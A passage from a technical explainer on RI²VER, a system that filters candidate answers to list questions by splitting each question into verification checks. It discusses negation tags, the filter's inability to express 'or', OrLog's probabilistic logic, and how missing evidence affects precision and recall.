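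Splitting makes almost no difference for simple questions. "Which album has John Reuben as performer?" has one condition, so its factual question is the original question with the candidate's name filled in. Asking the question whole loses 1.21 points, almost the same as the 1.16 lost by removing the category question. For intersection questions, asking the question whole loses 8.43 points, while removing the category question loses 0.74, so nearly all of the 8.43-point loss seems to come from not checking the two conditions separately.

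These comparisons are rough because the combined effect of two changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the whole-question version fetched an extra passage for each candidate. If it didn't, some of its loss comes from having less evidence. They also give no error margins, so differences of around a point could be noise.

Removing the category question has one large effect, a 4.30-point loss on composition questions, which Chen and colleagues don't explain. One plausible explanation, which they didn't test, is the mix-up between film and director. Without the category question, the only check on *Bumblebee* is whether there is a movie "directed by" *Bumblebee* and written by Christina Hodson. The passage mentions a movie, a director and Hodson, so the verifier might wrongly answer "True". In an intersection question, both conditions apply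 to the answer itself, so there is no intermediate item to confuse it with. Having fewer checks can't be the whole explanation, because simple questions also have only one factual question but lose only 1.16 points.

### Why splitting the question can help

A verifier that judges all parts of a claim at once can accept it on evidence for only one part, as with *New Faces* in the Brooks list. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in fact-checking.

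Splitting doesn't always help, though. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues also tried breaking claims into two to four facts and checking each one against the same document. This required two to four times as many checks, but GPT-4's results hardly changed and those for smaller checkers were mixed.

Using the same document may explain this. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split rumours from Twitter into smaller claims and had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judge the whole rumour. The prompt included people's verdicts on the smaller claims. F1 was 0.564 without splitting, 0.587 when every smaller claim came with the same evidence, and 0.627 when each came with its own. When Qwen's own verdicts replaced the human ones, the last two scores fell to 0.434 and 0.596. Repeating the same evidence lowered F1 much more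 when the verdicts contained mistakes.

RI²VER searches for separate evidence for each factual question, which fits the favourable case and may explain why splitting helps so much on intersection questions. The match isn't exact, because Akhter and colleagues had people select the evidence, and their model weighed the verdicts on the smaller claims instead of requiring every claim to pass.

### Questions that can't be split cleanly

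Composition questions are harder to split than intersection questions. By the definition that Amouyal and colleagues give for them, a person $a$ is a correct answer to the Hodson question if

$$\exists m:\ \text{wrote}(\text{Hodson}, m) \wedge \text{directed}(a, m)$$

which means that there is some film $m$ that Hodson wrote and $a$ directed. The question never names the film, but it has to be the same one in both parts. Splitting it into "Has [answer] directed a movie?" and "Did Christina Hodson write a movie?" would lose that connection, and every film director would pass.

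The worked example therefore keeps both parts in one question: 'Is there a movie that is directed by "[answer]" and written by Christina Hodson?' This question is logically correct but harder to check. The search for extra evidence has to find a passage about *Bumblebee* without using its title, and the verifier has to connect the two facts, possibly from two passages.

Balepur and colleagues handled such questions by naming the missing item. Their prompt has the model identify claims that refer to the same thing, give that thing a label, and replace the label with a name before checking the claims. For the Hodson question, the claims would be "[answer] directed [film]" and "Christina Hodson wrote [film]", which are both easy to check once the film is named.

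In a list filter, the model would need an extra call for each candidate to fill in the film, and it could choose the wrong one. Knight also directed *Kubo and the Two Strings*, and if the model chose that film, the claim about Hodson would fail and the filter would drop a correct answer. A system could avoid this by first finding all of Hodson's films and then checking each candidate against them, but it could still drop a correct director if a film were missing from that list.

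### The price of an extra question

Each added question gives the verifier another chance to reject a correct answer. In the earlier example, three checks each pass 95% of correct answers. If their mistakes are independent, about 86% of correct answers pass all three. That is close to the worst case of 85%, which occurs when no two checks reject the same correct answer. If all three checks reject the same correct answers, 95% pass.

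An estimated 87% of the smaller Llama's correct answers survive on QAMPARI. If the model follows the worked examples, an average QAMPARI question has 2.2 checks, which implies that a correct answer passes each check roughly 94% of the time. On RoMQA, an estimated 73% survive, and with three checks per question the pass rate would be roughly 90%. If each RoMQA check were as reliable as those on QAMPARI, about 83% would survive. Having more checks therefore explains only part of the loss on RoMQA, and the individual checks also seem to reject correct answers more often.

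Whether another verification question is worth asking depends on how many wrong answers are left. Suppose a question has 13 correct answers and the list still contains 17 wrong ones, as the smaller Llama's does on average after filtering. By the break-even rule given earlier, another check that passes 95% of correct answers raises F1 if it removes more than about 9% of the wrong ones. If only two wrong answers remain, it must remove more than a third of them on average. The best degree of splitting also depends on the verifier, as Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) found for database queries in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*.

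A more lenient rule could keep candidates that pass most of their checks. Balepur and colleagues scored answers by the share of claims that GPT-3.5 judged true. Correct answers averaged 89% and wrong ones 58% on ordinary trivia questions, compared with 61% and 49% on obscure questions. The 61% average means that at least 39% of the correct answers to obscure questions had at least one claim fail, so requiring every claim to pass would have rejected them. The checks should be more reliable with retrieved text.

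But a lenient rule works badly when a question has only two conditions. *New Faces*, a wrong answer, passes the category check and one of its two factual checks. A correct film with one missing piece of evidence passes the same number of checks, so counting passes doesn't distinguish the two.

### When a question is badly written

A reliable verifier can't make up for badly written questions. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that splitting a claim badly into parts can lead to the wrong verdict even if the verifier judges every part correctly. In a list filter, the same bad split applies to every candidate.

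Small changes in wording can change whether a model accepts a claim. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes changed the tense when it wrote claims. It rejected "Vienna has one bishop named Melchior Klesl" because Klesl is not the current bishop, but accepted the claim with "had". It also rejected the claim that the United Arab Emirates "has one tower named Burj Al Arab", because it interpreted this as meaning that the country has only one tower. One of RI²VER's worked examples avoids the tense problem by asking whether a footballer has "ever played" for a club.

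Category questions can go wrong too. "Who has published *Tetris* games?" starts with "who", but most answers are companies. If the model generates 'Is "[answer]" a person's name?', as it does for the conservatory question, the filter will reject Nintendo and every other company. It is harder to notice when the model leaves out a condition and the filter lets through every candidate that fails only that one.

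Chen and colleagues don't report how often their model writes faulty questions. The closest figure comes from *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions. Its developers examined 120 passages that a model had split into claims and found problems in 11 (9%). Five splits changed the meaning slightly, and three were incomplete. Correcting the faulty splits changed those passages' scores by only 0.07 on average.

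The same fault rate could do more damage in a list filter, because one failed check removes a candidate. If 9% of RI²VER's question sets contained a fault, about 90 of the 1,000 QAMPARI test questions would have a faulty set. Some of these faults would be harmless, but others could remove every correct answer. Every QAMPARI question has at least five answers, so an empty list is a useful warning sign, and a system could then write new verification questions and filter again. A high rejection rate is a weaker sign, because about nine in ten of the smaller Llama's candidates are wrong by the answer key and a good question may reject most of them.

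## How does the filter handle "not" and "or"?

RI²VER handles "not" by asking the question without it and reversing the verdict. Chen and colleagues' prompt for RoMQA includes the worked example "What highway system located in Tottori Prefecture is not maintained by Tottori Prefecture". (Tottori is a region of western Japan whose government maintains some of its roads.) The example splits this into three checks: whether the candidate is a highway system, whether it is in the prefecture, and whether the prefecture maintains it. The third check ends with a negation tag, which means that a candidate passes it if the answer is "False".

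| Check | Tag | Verifier's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in Tottori Prefecture? | none | True | Pass |
| Located in Tottori Prefecture? | none | False | Drop |
| Maintained by Tottori Prefecture? | negation | True | Drop |
| Maintained by Tottori Prefecture? | negation | False | Pass |

The filter keeps a candidate when $p^{+}_{l} > p^{-}_{l}$ for every untagged check and $p^{+}_{l} \le p^{-}_{l}$ for every tagged check. Only the RoMQA prompt mentions the tag, because QAMPARI has no questions with "not".

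Chen and colleagues say that positive wording is "empirically beneficial for the extra retrieval step and verification performance". They give no figure for the tag's effect, and they don't report separate RoMQA scores for questions with "not".

The tag may help partly because the verifier answers "False" when it lacks evidence. If the third check were "Is this highway system *not* maintained by Tottori Prefecture?", any candidate whose passages don't mention maintenance would get "False" and fail, which would probably remove many correct answers.

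The tag also creates a new source of error in question writing. If the model words a check positively but omits the tag, or adds the tag but leaves "not" in the question, the filter drops the right roads and keeps the wrong ones. Some negative conditions don't contain "not", as in "unpaved roads". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that models' accuracy on yes/no questions differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not".

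### Missing evidence has opposite effects

A "False" given for lack of evidence removes a candidate on an ordinary check but lets it pass a tagged one. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this asymmetry, but it follows from the prompts they print.

The immunologist Peter Doherty is a correct answer to the RoMQA question about Royal Society members who hold the Order of Australia and never worked for the University of Oxford. Probably no passage states that he never worked at Oxford, so the verifier answers "False" and he passes the tagged check. But if the search finds no passage about his Order of Australia, he fails the check for that honor and the filter drops him.

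The ecologist Robert May also belonged to the Royal Society and held the Order of Australia, but he was a professor at Oxford. The filter removes him only if it finds a passage about his job there. If the extra passage covers his work in Sydney and the original passage lists only his honours, the verifier answers "False" and he stays on the list.

Suppose the search finds the evidence that would settle a condition with probability $c$, and the verifier reads it perfectly.

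| | Right candidate survives | Wrong candidate survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | $c$ | 0 |
| Tagged check | 1 | $1 - c$ |

With $c = 0.8$, an ordinary check rejects a fifth of the right candidates, and a tagged check accepts a fifth of the wrong ones. Poor search therefore lowers recall on ordinary conditions and precision on negative ones.

How much harm this does depends on how many candidates have the excluded property. If a share $h$ of them have it, the share of wrong candidates among those that pass the tagged check is

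$$\frac{h(1-c)}{1-hc}$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the search finds evidence of an excluded property half the time. If 5% of the candidates worked at Oxford, about 2.6% of those that pass the condition "didn't work at Oxford" are wrong. Another of the prompt's examples asks for Sunni Islam figures who weren't Sufis. If 40% of the candidates were Sufis, 25% of those that pass would be wrong. Missing evidence is therefore a reasonable ground for accepting a negative condition only when the excluded property is rare.

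If the verifier answers "False" too readily because of the bias towards "no" described earlier, it removes right candidates on ordinary checks and keeps wrong ones on tagged checks. A verifier with a third answer for missing evidence could treat these cases separately.

### "Not" in searches

The tag affects only the second search, which looks for evidence about one candidate. The first search uses the original question, including the "not" and the property it excludes, and retrievers handle such queries badly. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) tested four embedding models on 3,452 queries such as "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport". For 73–89% of the queries, the document about the excluded subject was among the top five results. The query contains the excluded name, which makes documents about it look relevant.

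For the Royal Society question, the first search will therefore probably return many passages about Oxford academics. These take up places that could have gone to correct answers, but they may also contain the evidence the filter needs in order to remove people like May.

Kim and colleagues' remedy resembles the negation tag. GPT-4o mini writes the excluded part as a short positive query, here "Dayton International Airport", and the system subtracts each document's similarity to it:

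$$S(d) = s(d, q) - \beta\, s(d, q_{\text{trap}})$$

where $q$ is the original query, $q_{\text{trap}}$ is the query for the excluded part, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.3$, OpenAI's larger embedding model returned the excluded document in the top five for 54% of queries instead of 89%, and still found the right document for 94%. With $\beta = 1$, the four models returned the excluded document for only 3–4% of queries on average, but their recall fell from about 94% to 78–84%. A strong penalty also pushes down right documents that resemble the excluded one or mention it in passing.

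Positive wording may make little difference in the second search. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model edit documents to support the opposite of an original claim, producing 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. Two neural retrievers scored the original above the edited version in 52% and 56% of the pairs they could compare, close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25 did so in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those where the edit changed less than 2% of the text.

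RI²VER uses only a neural retriever on RoMQA. If that retriever is similarly insensitive to negation, it will find much the same passage whether or not a check contains "not". That would do little harm, because a passage that denies a claim is as useful to the verifier as one that supports it. Most of the tag's benefit may therefore come from the verification step, although Chen and colleagues report that the tag helps both retrieval and verification.

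### "Not" in questions and passages

Language models often answer as if "not" were missing. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right word the higher probability for 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negative ones, about the same as guessing. Five other open models scored between 45% and 58% on the negative prompts.

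The "not" shifted Llama's preference in the right direction in 97.4% of the pairs, but often not far enough. When Zhou and colleagues disabled part of the processing in the model's later layers, its accuracy on negative prompts rose to 67.8%. They conclude that the model can process negation, but that simple word associations often override the result. They tested the base model, whereas RI²VER uses the version Meta trained to follow instructions.

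Newer models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated 37–71% of the answers they had given correctly to the positive question, with Llama 3.1 8B at 71%, GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. They did so more often when they had been more confident in the original answer. The percentages don't carry over to a filter, because these questions are odd and a true-or-false check with a passage is easier, but they support keeping "not" out of the verification questions.

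The tag can't remove "not" from the passages. A test called NevIR measures how well systems handle negation in passages, using pairs that are nearly identical except for a negation. Each passage has its own query, and a system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random guessing would score 25%. A system that ignores the negation tends to rank the same passage first both times and so scores zero.

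Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, found that most retrievers scored below 25%. A small Llama 3.1 model that read both passages scored 29.7%, GPT-4o 70.1% and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 77.3%. People score 100%. In a similar test with a larger pool of passages, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, raised the score from 11% for a blend of three retrievers to 59% by having Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons before answering, grade each passage from 0 to 4. Llama's low score suggests that RI²VER's verifier may misread passages containing negation, and the other models' higher scores suggest that a newer model could do better, though ranking passages isn't the same as checking a claim.

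### Searching for several conditions at once

*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* compares 13 retrievers on queries that combine conditions. On QUEST, the best two found 42% of the right entities in their top 100 results, and BM25 found 20%. Most retrievers did better on queries with one condition or with "or" than on those with "and" or "not". Performance also fell as conditions were added. One of the two best, GritLM-7B, had a ranking score of about 0.35 with one condition and 0.13 with three. (The score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for right items near the top.)

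The study also includes an artificial test with 50,000 invented people, each described by a list of things they like. A typical query is "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" General knowledge about cookies or football doesn't help answer it. On queries that combine conditions, BM25 found 84% of the right people in its top 100. LogiCol, which shared first place on QUEST after training on similar queries, found less than 2%. Its success on QUEST therefore seems to depend more on associations between topics than on applying the conditions.

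One method in the study represents each condition separately and subtracts the excluded one. On "A but not B" queries, it scored 0.19 on QUEST and 0.37 on the artificial test, compared with 0.10 and 0.17 for the retriever it builds on. But it scored no more than 0.02 on queries joining three conditions with "and". Subtraction seems to work for exclusion, but adding representations together is a poor way to require every condition.

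### Why the filter can't express "or"

QUEST includes queries such as "films that are South Korean adventure comedies or Canadian fantasy comedies". If RI²VER turned this into one check for each kind of comedy, a film would have to be both kinds to pass, so the list would probably be empty.

Tags can't make the filter handle "or" correctly. Two checks have four possible pairs of answers, and "or" should accept the three that include at least one True. RI²VER accepts only one pair, because each check has a single passing answer, and a tag only changes which pair that is.

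Two simple changes could avoid the problem. The question-writing model could put the whole condition into one check, 'Is "[answer]" a South Korean adventure comedy or a Canadian fantasy comedy?' The verifier would then have to interpret "or" and judge several properties at once, which loses the advantage of splitting the question. Alternatively, the system could run the filter once for each half of the question and combine the two lists. This gives the right logic but takes more verifier calls, and the question-writing model has to detect that the question needs two lists.

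QAMPARI and RoMQA contain no "or" questions, so this limitation didn't affect Chen and colleagues' results. They did not test the filter on QUEST.

### OrLog: checks joined by a formula

Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, describe a system that handles "and", "or" and "not" together. It splits a query into simple statements, has a language model judge each one, and leaves the logic to a separate program. One of their examples is "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". A candidate $e$ is a correct answer if

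$$\text{museum}(e) \wedge \big(\text{paris}(e) \vee \text{amsterdam}(e)\big) \wedge \neg\,\text{art}(e)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". OrLog works in five steps.

1. A retriever finds 20 candidates.
2. Llama 3.3 70B sees one worked example, then writes the statements and the formula that joins them.
3. For each candidate and statement, a language model gets the candidate's name, usually a Wikipedia description, and a question such as "Is this predicate True or False?" (A predicate is a statement with a slot for the candidate.)
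4. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, calculates how likely the whole formula is to be true.
5. The system ranks the candidates by this probability.

In the third step, OrLog takes the model's raw scores for the words "True" and "False", without having it generate any text, and converts them into a probability. It uses the same formula as Shao and Huang's validity score, but applies it to one statement instead of the whole question.

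ProbLog considers every combination of true and false statements, and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the formula. If the statements are independent, "and" multiplies probabilities, "not" turns $p$ into $1-p$, and "or" turns $p$ and $q$ into $1-(1-p)(1-q)$. Suppose a science museum in Paris gets 0.98 for being a museum, 0.90 for Paris, 0.05 for Amsterdam and 0.20 for being an art museum. Its score is

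$$0.98 \times \big(1 - 0.10 \times 0.95\big) \times (1 - 0.20) \approx 0.71$$

If an art museum in Paris got 0.95 for the last statement and the same values for the others, its score would be 0.04. The statement about art is worded positively, and the program reverses it, much as RI²VER does with a tag.

The independence assumption isn't quite right here, since a museum in Paris is normally not also in Amsterdam. If a museum could be in only one of the two cities, the chance of it being in either would be $0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95$ instead of 0.905. The difference is small here but could be larger for other conditions.

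### What OrLog achieved

Hoveyda and colleagues tested OrLog on QUEST's 1,727 test queries. They compared it with having the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge each candidate against the whole query. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked candidate was right. E5 is a neural retriever.

| Method | BM25 candidates | E5 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's own ranking | 11.6 | 18.2 |
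| Whole query, name only | 15.5 | 19.2 |
| OrLog, name only | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| Whole query, with description | 18.5 | 26.3 |
| OrLog, with description | 22.1 | 30.8 |

With descriptions, OrLog was the best method for the top position. Without them, it did worse than judging the whole query, and with E5 it did worse than leaving the ranking unchanged, apparently because the model's estimates about individual statements were too unreliable without text to read. Even with descriptions, OrLog's advantage mostly disappeared over the top ten E5 candidates, where its precision was 13.1%, compared with 13.3% for whole-query judging.

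The scores are low partly because the candidates were poor. BM25 found at least one right entity for only 644 queries, and E5 for 981. So no method using E5's candidates could have put a right answer first for more than 57% of the queries.

The gains were largest for queries with "or". Hoveyda and colleagues found in the model's answers that it tended to treat "or" as "and", rejecting entities that didn't meet both conditions. Queries with "not" gained about two or three percentage points, and those with only "and" gained about two or less. OrLog, like RI²VER, reverses negative conditions outside the model. The gain for "not" is weak evidence that this helps, but OrLog also differs from whole-query judging in several other ways.

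One of these is that OrLog gives graded scores, while the model judging whole queries gives only "True" or "False". Graded scores make it easier to choose the best candidate, which could account for some of the improvement. But they should also help with "and" queries, where the gains were small, so the separate logic step probably matters for "or". When Hoveyda and colleagues instead added the statements and formula to the whole-query prompt, the score with E5 and descriptions fell from 26.3% to 24.1%.

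A small model can judge the statements, but the choice of model matters. With E5 candidates and descriptions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 30.3%, slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter version. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached only 16.0%, compared with 26.0% when it judged whole queries.

OrLog generated about six tokens per candidate, while whole-query judging generated 35 to 55. These counts exclude input text. OrLog's prompt includes the description for every statement, so the saving in total computation will be smaller unless the system reuses earlier processing.

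OrLog did better on an easier test in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, where the candidates were all the right entities and ten wrong ones. On QUEST, its ranking score was 0.870 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judging the statements. The same Qwen model scored 0.751 when it graded each candidate against the whole query, and GPT-Oss, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, scored 0.889 that way. On the artificial test, OrLog scored 0.920, Qwen 0.858 and GPT-Oss 0.970. Splitting the query made the small model nearly as good as the much larger one on QUEST, although OrLog also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama to write the formulas.

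### Graded scores and keep-or-drop verdicts

RI²VER could handle "or" without using probabilities. It could turn each check into "True" or "False" as it does now, then apply a formula like OrLog's to the verdicts instead of requiring all of them to pass. Probabilities add information about how sure the verifier was, which can reverse the order of two candidates. In this example, a question has three conditions joined by "and":

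| Candidate | Probability of "True" on each check | RI²VER's rule | Product of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | Keep | 0.17 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.45 | Drop | 0.44 |

RI²VER keeps candidate A, which has three doubtful checks, and drops candidate B, which narrowly fails one. A graded score ranks B well above A. This is an advantage if the probabilities are accurate, but models are often too confident, and multiplying the probabilities compounds their errors.

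OrLog ranks candidates but doesn't set a cut-off. To return a set of answers, someone would have to choose one using questions with known answers. The same cut-off would be stricter for questions with more conditions, because the product of the probabilities shrinks as conditions are added. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep a candidate with a probability of 0.8 on each of three conditions, which scores 0.51, but drop one with 0.8 on each of four, which scores 0.41.

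## What happens when the evidence is missing?

RI²VER drops a candidate whenever its passages don't show whether it meets an ordinary condition, because the verifier has to answer "False" if the text is insufficient. Most of the right answers it drops are lost for this reason. Chen and colleagues examined 100 wrongly dropped answers from each collection to find the cause.

| Why the filter dropped a right answer | QAMPARI | RoMQA |
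|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 83% | 73% |
| Wrong verdict | 12% | 26% |
| Fault in the answer key | 5% | 1% |

With the smaller Llama as reader, filtering lowers recall on QAMPARI by 9.4 points, from 69.5% to 60.2%. If the sample is representative, missing evidence accounts for about 7.8 of those points and wrong verdicts for only 1.1. On RoMQA, recall falls by 12.1 points, about 8.8 from missing evidence and 3.1 from wrong verdicts.

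The verifier therefore seldom misjudges the evidence it has. On QAMPARI, the filter removes about 13.5% of the right candidates, but wrong verdicts account for only about 1.6 percentage points of that loss. On RoMQA, wrong verdicts remove about 7% of the right candidates. RoMQA's questions have more conditions, and some have a negation tag. Missing evidence can't remove a right answer on a tagged check, so any loss there must come from a wrong verdict.

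"Insufficient evidence" covers two situations that Chen and colleagues don't count separately. The reader may have proposed a name because a passage supported part of the question, as with Renée Longy and Juilliard, or it may have answered from memory despite its instructions. In the second situation, the filter arguably should remove the name, since a model's memory also produces the invented answers that the filter is meant to exclude.

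By the rough counts given earlier, an average QAMPARI question has 13 correct answers, and the filtered list has 7.8 right items and 17 wrong ones. At best, better evidence would recover every right answer lost for lack of it, which would add about one item and raise F1 by about four points if no more wrong candidates got through.

### Searching for more

The obvious remedy is to give the verifier more text, and RI²VER already fetches one extra passage for each factual question. When Chen and colleagues removed this step, F1 on QAMPARI fell by 1.64 points for simple questions, 3.09 for intersection questions, and 3.10 for composition questions. On RoMQA it fell by 1.20 points. The larger drops for intersection and composition questions make sense because these typically need two passages, while the passage that produced a candidate is often enough to settle a simple question.

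Chen and colleagues also varied the number of extra passages from zero to five. One extra passage gave the best F1 on both collections, and each further passage lowered it. They suggest that QAMPARI questions need at most two passages, so any passage beyond the original and one extra is likely to be irrelevant and distract the verifier.

More surprisingly, recall fell slightly on both collections when passages were added, and it fell sharply on QAMPARI with four extra passages. An extra passage should have raised recall by supporting right answers that lacked evidence. The first extra passage did raise precision, clearly on QAMPARI and barely on RoMQA, so the second search seems useful mainly for rejecting wrong candidates. Without it, the verifier has only the passage that misled the reader, and may accept a claim that the passage suggests but doesn't state.

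Fetching more passages should have recovered some right answers if the missing evidence usually ranked second or third in the search. Either the evidence is mostly absent from the 1,000 passages the system searches, or the verifier can't find it in a longer text. Chen and colleagues favour a better retriever, but they don't report how often the evidence was in those 1,000 passages.

Searching repeatedly may not help much either. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters check claims against all of Wikipedia. For 128 of the claims, they knew which sentences held the evidence. A single search returned a complete set of those sentences for 109 claims. A procedure that generated several questions about each claim, then searched again for any still unanswered, did so for 112. It used more than four times as many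 model calls, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Satisfied, violated or unknown

Another option is not to treat missing evidence as failure. Kitzelmann, whose test of type checks on drug lists appeared earlier, gives each condition three possible verdicts. The evidence comes from Hetionet, a biomedical database that stores facts as links, such as one from a drug to a disease it treats. Kitzelmann assumes that every link in the database is true but that some true links are missing.

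| Condition | Satisfied | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type ("is a compound") | the type matches | the type differs | never |
| Relation ("treats disease D") | the link is present | never | the link is absent |
| Exclusion ("doesn't cause side effect S") | never | the link is present | the link is absent |

The filter drops a candidate only if it violates a condition. Each remaining candidate $x$ then gets a support score,

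$$\text{support}(x) = \frac{\text{number of conditions that } x \text{ satisfies}}{\text{number of conditions that a candidate could satisfy}}$$

An exclusion condition can never be satisfied, so it doesn't count towards the score. A compound's support is 1 if it has a recorded link to the disease and ½ if it doesn't.

RI²VER's negation tag treats exclusions the same way, letting a candidate pass when the evidence is missing. The two filters differ on relation conditions, which in Kitzelmann's scheme can raise a candidate's score but never remove the candidate. Under that scheme, David Effron would stay on the list of people who taught at both Curtis and Juilliard, even with one condition unknown.

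For "Which compounds treat disease D?", the filter could remove only items of the wrong type, which explains the small gain reported earlier (from 0.66 to 0.70). When the question added "but do not cause side effect S", precision rose from 0.17 to 0.62. Much of that gain came from the test's design, because Kitzelmann simulated the candidate lists by taking the right answers from the database and adding wrong ones, including compounds known to cause the side effect. Recall had to be 1.0 because every right answer was on the list and no link in the database could contradict a right answer.

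Kitzelmann then deleted 10% of the relevant links to imitate a less complete database. Precision stayed at 0.70 for the plain question but fell to 0.53 for the one with an exclusion, because the database no longer recorded some side effects. The average support of right answers fell from 1.00 to 0.95, as one would expect if a tenth of them had lost their link to the disease and their support had dropped to ½.

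This second test also allows a comparison that the study doesn't make. Suppose the filter had dropped every candidate whose relation condition was unknown, as RI²VER does. For the plain question, it would have lost about a tenth of the right answers but removed all the wrong ones. If $p$ is the precision of the list that keeps unknown cases, and $c$ is the share of true links that the database contains, then

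$$F_1(\text{keep}) = \frac{2p}{1+p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_1(\text{drop}) = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

Dropping unknown cases does better whenever $c > p$. Here $c$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.70, which gives an F1 of about 0.95 for dropping and 0.82 for keeping. The formulas assume a perfectly accurate database, so they overstate how well dropping works. They still show that keeping unknown cases works better when the evidence is patchy and the candidates are already good.

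### How often text contradicts a wrong answer

Unlike Hetionet, a text collection can contradict a relation condition. A film normally has one main director, so a passage that names David Lynch as the director of *The Elephant Man* refutes the claim that Mel Brooks directed it. Passages rarely contradict conditions that allow several values, such as where someone taught.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and had another model compare claims from them with Wikipedia. On subjects it covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and left 30.5% unsettled. Nobody knows how many of the unsettled claims were false. Wikipedia contradicted only about 4% of the claims it didn't support, so a filter that dropped only contradicted claims would have kept nearly all the unsupported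 ones.

An experiment described earlier shows that keeping candidates when evidence is missing could make RI²VER's lists worse. When Chen and colleagues removed the factual questions, only the category question could drop a candidate, which is close to Kitzelmann's rule for a question without exclusions. F1 fell by up to 24 points. The smaller Llama proposes too many wrong candidates to keep each one by default.

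### Drop, keep or mark as unconfirmed

A system that recognises an unknown case can handle it in three ways. The table assumes that no passage states whether Longy taught at Curtis (she did) or whether Effron taught at Juilliard (he didn't).

| Policy | Longy and Effron | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | both disappear | loses right answers that are poorly documented | lists that people will use without checking, and noisy candidates |
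| Keep | both stay | wrong answers look as reliable as right ones | early searches where an omission is worse than an extra item |
| Mark as unconfirmed | both appear, labelled | someone has to read and resolve the labels | research with a human reviewer, or a system that can search further |

Someone compiling a list of drugs to investigate would probably rather see a doubtful compound than miss a useful one, while someone who wants a quick answer to a trivia question would rather have doubtful answers left out. Marking doubtful answers also shows a reviewer which condition is unconfirmed. For example, a reviewer who sees "Juilliard confirmed, Curtis not found" knows to look up Curtis.

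Precision, recall and F1 treat every item as either on the list or off it, so an experiment scored with them can't show the benefit of marking items whose evidence is missing.

The policy could also vary by condition. A film's director is almost always on record, so if a detailed article on a film doesn't mention Brooks, that is good evidence that he didn't direct it. The lack of any mention of a minor teaching post is much weaker evidence that someone never held it, but RI²VER applies the same rule to both.

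### Can a model tell that evidence is missing?

Marking depends on a verifier that uses the "unknown" verdict correctly. RI²VER's verifier doesn't have that verdict, but fact-checking systems often do, with mixed results.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims paired with passages written for other claims. The models could answer "not enough information", which was normally the correct answer. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters still labelled 14% of the claims true, false or disputed, and one with 27 billion did so for 7%. In a more elaborate version of the check, the smaller model proposed quotations and then audited them. It rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, using as evidence a passage about a prank website called React 365.

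The larger model was also more reluctant to decide when it had the proper evidence. It answered "not enough information" for 151 of the 300 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one, although that was the right verdict for only 45. One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage reported the same jail term for a pair who had thrown bacon at a man. The smaller model accepted the claim, and the larger one declined because the passage didn't name the two men. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models differed in how readily they decided, and that none distinguished the two situations well. They caution that developing the prompt with the smaller model may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

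An "unknown" verdict is only a weak sign that evidence is missing. In their study of where errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the checks on small collections that held little besides the relevant evidence. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims, although the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. For 15 of those 33, the model itself gave no definite verdict. For the other 18, automatic rules overruled a definite verdict, often because the model's answer was inconsistent with its own reading of the passages. In a separate test, they gave ten models identical passages. Depending on the model, between 8% and 38% of the claims with a definite answer ended as "not enough information", mostly because the model itself gave no definite verdict.

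Related but inconclusive text causes the opposite error. The same study included 65 claims that, according to the annotators, Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. The system judged 49 of them correctly when it searched the small collections, which often contained nothing on the subject, but only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. Nearly all the errors in the Wikipedia search were definite verdicts, though some of those may rest on evidence that the annotators overlooked. A list filter usually faces this situation, because its second search nearly always finds some passage that resembles the question.

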